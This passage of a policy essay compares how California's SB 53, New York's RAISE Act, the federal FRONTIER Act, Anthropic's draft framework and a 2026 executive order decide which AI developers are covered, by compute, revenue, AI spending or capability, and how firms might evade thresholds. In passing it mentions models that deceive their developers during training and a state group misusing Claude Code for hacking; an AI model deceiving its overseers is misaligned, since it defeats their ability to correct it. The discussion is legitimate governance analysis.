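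A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare small firms paperwork they can't afford. It works less well for a lab that has little revenue but can raise a billion dollars from investors, because it can afford both the training run and the legal work.

### How the bill became narrower

The combination of compute and money goes back to SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and a new state board could have updated the scope by regulation. After the veto, Newsom asked for the report that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues delivered in June 2025. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 based on the report's recommendations.

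The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed an earlier version 10–0, and Wiener then narrowed the bill to address opponents' objections. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. He also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

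The most important change in the long run may be to who can update the definition of a covered developer. The earlier version let the Attorney General do so by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature every year, and only the legislature can act on them. This prevents an executive office from extending the law to thousands of firms on its own, but it also means that correcting an outdated threshold requires a new statute.

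### Would Airbnb be a frontier developer?

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argued that the law gives a bad result for fine-tuned open-weight models whichever way officials count compute. In his first example, Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer customers' questions. If officials add the compute from Qwen's original training to that from the fine-tuning, Airbnb might count as having trained a frontier model. With revenue of about $11 billion in 2024, it would also be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, even though it had only adapted an existing model for customer service.

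Conversely, if officials count only the compute a firm adds itself, companies like Cursor could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model and sell the result with almost no oversight.

Curl bases this argument on the definition of a frontier model and doesn't discuss the extra condition in the definition of a frontier developer, which is that the *person* must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Airbnb could therefore own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. To become one, it would have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own on fine-tuning, which would cost about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier.

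The better reading is that California counts all the compute when it classifies the model and only the developer's own compute when it decides who is responsible. A lawyer could argue that Airbnb "uses" Alibaba's compute when it builds on Qwen, but then everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would meet the compute condition automatically, and the condition would add nothing to the definition. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

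Airbnb is probably outside the law even without the condition. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, along with other companies' models. As Curl notes, Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it used for training, but the standard formula gives an estimate. Alibaba has said that its largest open-weight Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 36 trillion tokens:

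6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of California's threshold, and typical fine-tuning would add less than 1%. Curl's question would matter to Airbnb only if it built on a far larger model.

### Would Cursor escape?

The same formula can be applied to Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot reported training it on about 30 trillion tokens in two stages, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25. If that was a quarter of the pretraining compute alone, Cursor's reinforcement learning would add to the total, but it would have to have used more than three times as much compute as all the pretraining to bring the total over 10^26.

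Composer 2 was probably not a frontier model in California, however its compute is counted. The model was too small, so Cursor didn't need to rely on the condition about the developer's own compute. That condition can't help Cursor now that it trains models from scratch, because all the compute is its own.

The condition will matter more as open-weight models get larger. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second firm trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model, but neither firm used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report for the model or report an accident involving it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second firm would become a provider, because it added half the original training compute and the threshold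 is one-third.

Curl proposes a compromise: count all the compute, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover the second firm in the example if AI is its main business, and leave out Airbnb. However, officials would have to decide what "substantial" means, and a firm would still need to know how much compute went into a model someone else trained. A simpler amendment would keep the present test and add the EU's rule for modifiers. A firm would then also become a frontier developer if it added more than a third of the original compute and the total passed 10^26.

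Curl also suggests counting the teacher's compute toward a distilled model's total. New York's legislature had already tried to address distillation differently.

### New York before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's bill became law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the bill as passed used the same compute threshold as California's but considered compute cost instead of revenue. A model counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total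 on compute for training frontier models. Universities were exempt for academic research.

The cost floor would have become more important each year. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same run falls below the $100 million floor within about a year. From then on, the floor rather than the compute threshold would determine which models the law covered, and the amount of compute needed to reach the floor would keep rising without any action by the legislature. The law would therefore exclude firms that could reach 10^26 operations only because chips had become cheaper, even if their models were just as dangerous as those covered earlier.

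The distillation clause would have closed a smaller gap than it appears to, because it mainly extended the duties of companies that already trained frontier models to cover their smaller models. The 70-billion-parameter student model in the earlier example would cost about $9 million to train, so it would count as a frontier model if its teacher did. But a firm that had made only this student would not be a large developer, because it would have spent far less than $100 million. A startup that distilled a rival's model would have had no duties, and neither would one that fine-tuned a student on a thousand examples for a few dollars.

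The March 2026 amendments removed the $100 million floor and the distillation clause, and brought New York's definitions close to California's, with the heaviest duties starting at $500 million in revenue. A laboratory with no sales that had spent $300 million on frontier training would have been a large developer under the original law, but no longer qualifies because it lacks the revenue. The amended law does cover an online retailer with $5 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model for $90 million, although the original would not have. Large laboratories also no longer have to treat small distilled models as frontier models.

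Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the states use similar definitions, developers only need to calculate their training compute once. But the definitions may diverge because each legislature can amend its own law, and California has a scheduled opportunity to change its definition every year.

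### California's first review

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the three definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed. The department accepted comments only through an online form, which closed at the end of May. It said it would use the comments in its report and might share them with the public under the submitters' names, but its page on the review lists no comments.

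The statute only lets the department recommend changes to the definition, although Curl writes that the department "can update this definition". If the legislature acted on the department's recommendations in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped accepting comments. If the training compute of leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about ninefold over those nineteen months.

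The department must consider early notice, simplicity and outside verification, as well as comments from interested groups and the thresholds set in federal law and international standards. It must adopt a federal definition to the extent that the definition fits the purposes of California's law. A federal threshold could therefore change California's recommendations even if Congress let the state keep its own law.

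The statute also states that "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to cover firms that are themselves at the frontier. These aims favour raising the threshold as the leading firms advance, but they don't mention danger. The department could reasonably cite the law's wider purpose of managing catastrophic risk and recommend keeping 10^26 even after many ordinary models pass it.

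The choice also depends on what the legislature wants to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. It lists the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages those risks for years. It also predicts that the state will need a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

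If the goal is to gather evidence, leaving out a laboratory that uses its model only for its own research is a much worse mistake than covering an extra firm that only has to publish a short report. The laboratory might be the first to automate AI research, and it might say little about it publicly. This is an argument for extending the internal-use summaries to frontier developers with no revenue, which the legislature could do without changing the compute threshold.

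The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports regular updates for a different reason. It says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps revising its definition of "frontier" as more firms gain powerful capabilities. People who want strict rules and people who want few can therefore agree that the threshold needs review, though they would probably move it in different directions.

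### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It is part of a wider plan called the Great American AI Act and grew out of a discussion draft that circulated in June. Like California's law, the bill uses a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and gives larger developers more duties (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors.

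The federal bill differs in scope mainly because officials could adjust its definitions by rule. A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would write the bill's other rules and license the auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General a similar power, but Wiener removed it. Biden's executive order also gave one to the Commerce Department. Companies would be less certain of their future status, but officials could respond within months if a smaller model turned out to be dangerous.

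Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the act would also override state laws governing frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Any mistake in the federal definition would then apply nationwide, and states could not use a broader definition to cover firms it missed.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic (2026) recommends covering a developer only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers of such models should have to submit them to independent evaluation and that the government should be able to block dangerous ones.

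On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of the criticism was about other parts of the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and only after persuading a federal court. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

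| Law or proposal | Models | Companies with the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates |
| New York, June 2025 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million compute cost, or distilled for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| New York, amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26, adjustable by rule | Tiers by size of developer |
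| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending |

Anthropic's rule would cover a company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but California's would not. A laboratory that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $300 million and spent $800 million on research would have California's lighter duties but no duties under Anthropic's rule. If Anthropic's version replaced the state laws, that laboratory might no longer have to report accidents to anyone.

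Counting only revenue from AI would also solve Curl's problem with Airbnb, since nearly all of Airbnb's income comes from booking fees. But AI revenue is harder to measure than total revenue. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, so it could argue that either a lot or very little of its advertising income is "AI-derived". In practice, this wouldn't affect whether Meta is covered, because its research spending is far above $1 billion.

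### David Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the lower compute threshold the day after the leak. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the rules would cost small developers relatively more than large ones and so help the established laboratories.

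Sacks is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. Leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford. If compute were the only test, the law would already cover far more than the leading laboratories, and the number of firms covered would grow every year.

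Anthropic's framework considers revenue and research spending as well as compute, so a startup that spends $14 million on training would be exempt unless it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the number of firms above the thresholds as small. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026) names only five firms: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

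Five is probably too low. Amazon and Microsoft both spend well over $1 billion a year on AI research, so either would qualify with a single model above 10^25 operations. Cursor may qualify too. By the estimate above, its own share of Composer 2's training was about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. In November 2025 it announced that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $1 billion, all of it from an AI product. Cursor started in 2022, so a firm could become a covered developer about four years after its founding.

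Cursor gives Sacks some support, since it is the kind of company he says the rule would reach. But a firm with $1 billion in sales can pay for an outside evaluator, and such firms are far fewer than "most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a stronger point when he says "eventually", because as training gets cheaper, nearly every software company with $500 million in AI revenue will be able to train a model above 10^25. The compute threshold will then exclude almost none of them, and the money tests would decide who is covered.

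Huxiu makes a related criticism from outside the American debate. It argues that Anthropic and its closest rivals would spend the least to adapt because they already have safety teams and evaluation procedures, while a newcomer that crossed the thresholds would have to build both at once. Almost any rule with a threshold has this problem. A one-year transition period for newly covered firms would reduce it without exempting them permanently.

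The best argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that introducing a capability-based threshold may make sense. A threshold of 10^27 would fit Sacks's idea of a true frontier company, but it would leave out models that match what the leaders could do only a year earlier, and some of those may be dangerous. The lower threshold covers them along with some harmless models, which does little damage if the main duty is to publish a safety framework. If a company had to wait for an evaluator's approval before each release, Sacks's complaint would carry more weight, and a higher threshold with a power to add individual models below it would be better.

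## Covering companies by what they spend on AI

Anthropic's framework would cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and trains a large enough model, even if it sells nothing. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for using research spending alone. Their proposal would cover any company with a large enough research budget, whatever models it trains.

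### The $1 billion trigger

Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, a newly funded laboratory would be covered as soon as it adopted a budget above that threshold.

Covered research means any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models, particularly deep neural networks, on large and varied datasets. It must also have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems in several fields, and adapt or reason at least about as well as a typical person. A bank that spent $2 billion on software to detect fraud would be outside the definition. Because the aim need only be foreseeable, a laboratory should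 not be able to avoid coverage by claiming a narrower aim for a model that anyone could see would be general.

The wording is illustrative, and a legislature could pick another amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what duties covered companies should have, which could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

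### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's first reason is that models change faster than the companies that make them. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule based on OpenAI's budget would have covered the company both before and after that release. It would also avoid a problem that automated research creates for rules based on compute. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a stronger model with a tenth of the compute, regulators using a compute rule have to decide whether the second model is covered because the first one was.

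Spending levels have been less stable than the list of leading companies. When the proposal came out, $1 billion a year was a plausible threshold for identifying a frontier laboratory. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of that money went to running models for customers, but legislators would have to update a spending threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but expect the updates to be less frequent and easier for non-specialists.

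Their second reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company operates. A developer might fail to protect a new training method from theft by a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a danger by connecting a capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons to a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A drug maker's actions, by contrast, rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one by one.

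Finally, nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and change the software around them. A law that requires a report for each new model has to say which of these changes produces one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and report separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Someone would still have to judge which gains are large, but a mistake would affect one report, not whether the law covered the company.

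Leicht also supports the idea in *AI Is Not A Product*. He wants policy to focus on the companies building models and on who controls data and compute, because he thinks rules about AI's outputs will be untenable.

### Research, compute or revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention several variants, including one that counts only spending on compute. Three invented companies show how much the choice of variant matters: a laboratory with no sales, a large retailer with a small AI unit, and an efficient developer that makes strong models cheaply. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

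| | Laboratory with no sales | Large retailer | Efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research spending | 1,400 | 400 | 200 |
| Of which compute | 900 | 150 | 120 |
| Total revenue | 0 | 60,000 | 90 |
| Over $1 billion on AI research? | Yes | No | No |
| Over $1 billion on compute? | No | No | No |
| Over $500 million revenue? | No | Yes | No |

A threshold based on research spending gives the most sensible result for the first two companies. It covers the laboratory, which California's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt from the heavier duties, and it doesn't count the retailer's grocery income. But the retailer could be using its $400 million AI budget to train a dangerous model, and it would have no duties until that budget more than doubled.

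A threshold based on compute spending would have to be lower to cover the laboratory, because the other $500 million of its budget goes to salaries and data. But compute spending is easier to check. A cloud company's invoice shows what a customer bought, while two people could classify the same engineer's salary differently, one as AI research and the other as product design.

None of the three triggers covers the efficient developer. A lower threshold could, but a research spending trigger of $150 million a year would also cover many startups with unremarkable models.

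### The version before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a spending test to its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that meets the compute threshold is a *large* frontier developer if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the previous 36 months. A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

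According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require every frontier developer to report on new models and serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government, and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed the framework. Very large ones would have to hire licensed auditors to assess continuously whether their precautions were good enough. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

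The bill's $1 billion threshold is much easier to reach than the Carnegie paper's because it covers three years of spending, so an average of about $333 million a year is enough. If the retailer in the table kept spending $400 million a year, it would reach $1.2 billion and could count as a large frontier developer. The efficient developer would reach only $600 million.

The laboratory with no sales would spend $4.2 billion over three years, more than three times as much as the retailer. It still would not count as a large frontier developer, because it lacks the required $50 million in revenue. It would have to file reports on models it released, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. California's revenue test leaves the same gap, and Congress could close it here by deleting the revenue condition.

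The bill does improve on California's timing. Officials would repeat the calculation on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company's duties could begin before the calendar year ended. The company would have at least 90 days after first qualifying to publish its framework.

### Splitting the budget

A company with a $1.05 billion research budget could divide it among several subsidiaries and claim that none of them had spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with such evasion in other fields, and they cite four doctrines. Some of these would be much more useful here than others.

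Common-control tests are the most useful because they set a rule for which companies to count together. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most of its directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. An affiliate test in an AI law likewise defines control, then adds up the spending of all companies under the same control.

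Labour law has a looser version, the integrated-enterprise test. It treats separate companies as one employer based on how connected their operations are, whether they share managers and owners, and whether one office controls labour relations for all of them. In a 1965 case about an Alabama radio station, the Supreme Court accepted that the federal labour board could treat the station and its sister stations as one business. An AI version might depend on whether companies share researchers, chips and model parameters. It would cover arrangements that an ownership test misses, but a company would find it harder to predict whether it would be grouped with others.

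Veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for their company's obligations, usually because they have abused the company's separate legal existence. Courts use it sparingly. The paper cites *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a man hit by a taxi sued an owner who had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. Courts also rarely order substantive consolidation, which combines the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy. The appeals court refused it in *Owens Corning*, which the paper also cites. A regulator that relied on either doctrine might spend years in court over whether the law applied.

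A hypothetical corporate group shows how the first two tests would work. Its founder owns 60% of a parent company and all of a separate testing company.

| Company | Owner | AI research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training company | Parent, 100% | $550 million |
| Data company | Parent, 100% | $250 million |
| Testing company | Founder, 100% | $250 million |
| Partner laboratory | Parent, 30%; outside investors, 70% | $300 million |

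No company spends more than $1 billion on its own. The parent's two subsidiaries together spend $800 million, still below the threshold. A test that includes everything under common control also counts the testing company, because the founder controls both it and the parent, and this brings the total to $1.05 billion. Banking law's 25% test also counts the partner laboratory, which raises the total to $1.35 billion. If the founder gave the testing company to a friend who kept the same staff and managers, an ownership test would no longer count it, but an integrated-enterprise test probably still would.

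The law must also specify how to count payments within the group. If the training company's $550 million includes $150 million that it paid the testing company for work listed in the table, the group's total counts that $150 million twice. Counting it once reduces the total from $1.05 billion to $900 million, and the group is no longer covered.

The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could exclude subsidiaries that a parent owns directly, which are the most common kind. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix it.

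Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. That seems right for the leaders, since nobody would believe that Google had spent less than $1 billion. A privately owned group spending $1.1 billion would attract much less attention.

### What counts as spending

Even an honest company would need instructions for adding up its AI budget.

Large companies use the same data centre for many purposes. Suppose a data centre costs $3 billion a year to run and uses 20% of its chip time to train general-purpose models, 50% to choose advertisements and 30% to serve cloud customers. The training share of the cost is $600 million. If the company had recorded 35% of the chip time as training, that share would be $1.05 billion. A regulator could require companies to allocate the cost in proportion to logged chip-hours, and could specify how to treat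 idle time.

Whether buying chips takes a laboratory past a spending threshold can depend on when the rule counts the cost. If a laboratory buys $4 billion of chips that will last five years, ordinary accounting spreads the cost at $800 million a year, so the chips alone would never take it past $1 billion. Counting the cash when the laboratory pays it would put the laboratory far above $1 billion in the first year and leave nothing to count in the next four. The House bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company treats them in its accounts, so the purchase would stay in the 36-month total for three years and then drop out, with two years of use remaining.

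Cloud companies often invest in AI laboratories partly by giving them credits for computing time. A laboratory that received $900 million in credits and spent $300 million in cash would have a budget of $1.2 billion if credits count, or $300 million if they don't. Credits buy the same training as cash, so the law should count them when the laboratory uses them, at the price another customer of that size would pay.

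Joint projects leave a similar gap. If two companies each put $700 million into a jointly owned laboratory, the laboratory spends $1.4 billion and is covered. If they only sign a contract to share the work, each spends $700 million and neither is covered. Counting the project's full spending toward each partner would remove this reason to choose the contract.

The definition of AI research may cause the most disputes. The Carnegie definition depends on the aim of the work, so a company could say that a project was meant to improve its search engine and produced a general model by accident. The House bill counts any money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. This is harder to dispute, but it includes work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The extra breadth is a limited problem because, to be covered, a company must also have trained a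 model using more than 10^26 operations.

The bill's definition also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could stay under that threshold by testing its models less. Casper and colleagues proposed excluding safety work from compute totals, and the same exclusion would suit a spending threshold.

### What French firms did at 50 employees

Economists have studied how companies respond to size thresholds, most thoroughly in France. French firms have had to set up a works council, share profits with their staff and meet various other duties once they reach 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these rules in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

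In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. Garicano and Van Reenen explain in an earlier article that France has a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The firms in the cluster are also unusually productive, which suggests that some of them would have grown if the duties that begin at 50 had not discouraged it. A larger cluster and a larger gap above it imply that firms will give up more to avoid the duties, so economists can use the distribution to estimate how much the duties cost firms.

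By this method, the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. The total cost came to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, so much of the estimate depends on how rigid French wages are. Workers lost the most and small firms gained.

It also depends on whether the firms really had 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcounts that firms declared on their tax returns with headcounts rebuilt from payroll records. The cluster at 49 appeared in the declared figures but not in the payroll figures. The share of firms under-reporting their headcount jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

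In practice, a firm's legal duties depended on the size it declared. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% as declared size passed 49, but hardly changed as actual size did. A companion paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), explains how firms got away with under-reporting. The legal headcount was hard to calculate, workers and unions could not get the information needed to check it, and firms faced no real penalty for a false tax declaration. Firms that under-reported also seem to have grown about as fast as the others. The rules may therefore have cost the economy much less than 3.4% of GDP, an estimate that assumes firms obeyed them.

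### Would companies cluster below $1 billion?

A $1 billion spending threshold would probably not produce a visible cluster of companies just below it, if only because there are too few companies to form one. The leading companies spend so far above the threshold that they could not drop below it and remain leaders. A smaller laboratory that held its budget at $990 million to avoid $10 million of audits would save about 1% of its spending and might fall behind its competitors.

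Like French firms and the conglomerates that shifted their sales between industries, AI companies would be more tempted to change their reported figures than their actual spending. A laboratory with $1.03 billion in research spending could fall below the $1 billion threshold by reclassifying $40 million as customer support. The French evidence suggests that whether companies misreport depends largely on whether anyone checks and how large the penalty is. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could be fined up to $1 million per day for each violation, or up to $365 million over a year.

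Regulators would also need an independent source to check companies' reported spending, like the French payroll records. They could use invoices from cloud and chip companies to check compute spending. They could check salaries against claims for the federal research tax credit, since companies have a reason to report as much research as they can in those claims. The tax definition differs from both AI definitions, so the totals wouldn't match exactly, but a company that claimed the credit for $900 million of AI salaries and reported $500 million to the AI regulator would need to explain the difference.

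### Dangerous models from cheap developers

The main objection to a spending trigger is that a company may not need $1 billion to build something dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues cited DeepSeek as a company that such rules could miss. LawAI, commenting on their draft in April 2025, agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable for now.

DeepSeek is a slightly less extreme case than it looks, because its $6 million figure for V3 excludes costs that an annual research budget would include. Still, a company could spend many times $6 million and remain far below $1 billion.

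Ball and Ramakrishnan call the objection "perhaps more concerning" than evasion. They reply that a law aimed at the most advanced companies will still be necessary even if dangerous abilities spread, because those companies will pose distinctive risks, for example from models that deceive their developers during training. If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier could build models useful for biological weapons, a second company-based rule might cover them. If many could, they say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

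Later evidence has strengthened the objection. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how cheap improvements after training can narrow the gap between leading models and others. In one experiment it cites, a model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by generating several answers and repeatedly combining them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on some prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

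Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should add rules for companies, cloud services and AI agents to their rules for models. Their evidence supports the doubts about training compute raised in the Carnegie paper, but it weakens the case for relying on a large research budget. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. A spending rule would cover Anthropic, which could watch for such misuse, but if the group had used a downloaded model, there might have been no covered company able to watch for it.

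Distillation makes the problem worse, because copying another company's work lowers the copier's research budget. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying a rival's capabilities through a platform designed to evade detection. If the accusation is true, the rival paid part of the cost of developing Moonshot's model. American officials would also struggle to check the budget of a private company in Beijing. In his newsletter Interconnects AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects an open-weight model to reach the level of capability that worries regulators soon, and sees growing support for banning such models.

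A legislature could keep the spending trigger for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting trade secrets and screening staff, and add a separate route for dangerous models from developers that spend less. Meeting either test would have to be enough to bring a company under the law. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet all of its tests, so a company with a model below 10^26 operations has no duties, however dangerous the model is. Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them, even if a company with a $100 million budget released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

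## Defining developers by what their models can do

A capability test covers models that perform well enough on set tasks, so it could include a dangerous model built with too little compute or money for the other rules to apply.

Legislators can write a capability test in three ways. A fixed threshold covers every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into a practice network in at least half of its attempts. A relative test covers models that are close to the best of their time. A trait list is a set of abilities written into the statute, and regulators and courts decide which systems have them.

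### A bar that outsiders can't see

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for a threshold based on hacking ability. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. The definition leaves out compute, revenue, spending and every danger except hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was bad at breaking into computers.

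Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The order doesn't specify the capability threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that it leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, apparently so that a definition will emerge from the classified work. The threshold may also change. Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the agencies must "maintain" the tests as well as develop them, presumably to keep up with better models, and contrasts this with the EU's public criteria.

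By early August officials had finished the framework for these reviews, but they declined to publish it. Outsiders know its definition only through unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, by their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two conditions. If that is right, the framework is narrower than the order. "State-of-the-art" is a relative test, so a closed model could be good enough at hacking to worry the NSA and still fall outside the framework because better models exist.

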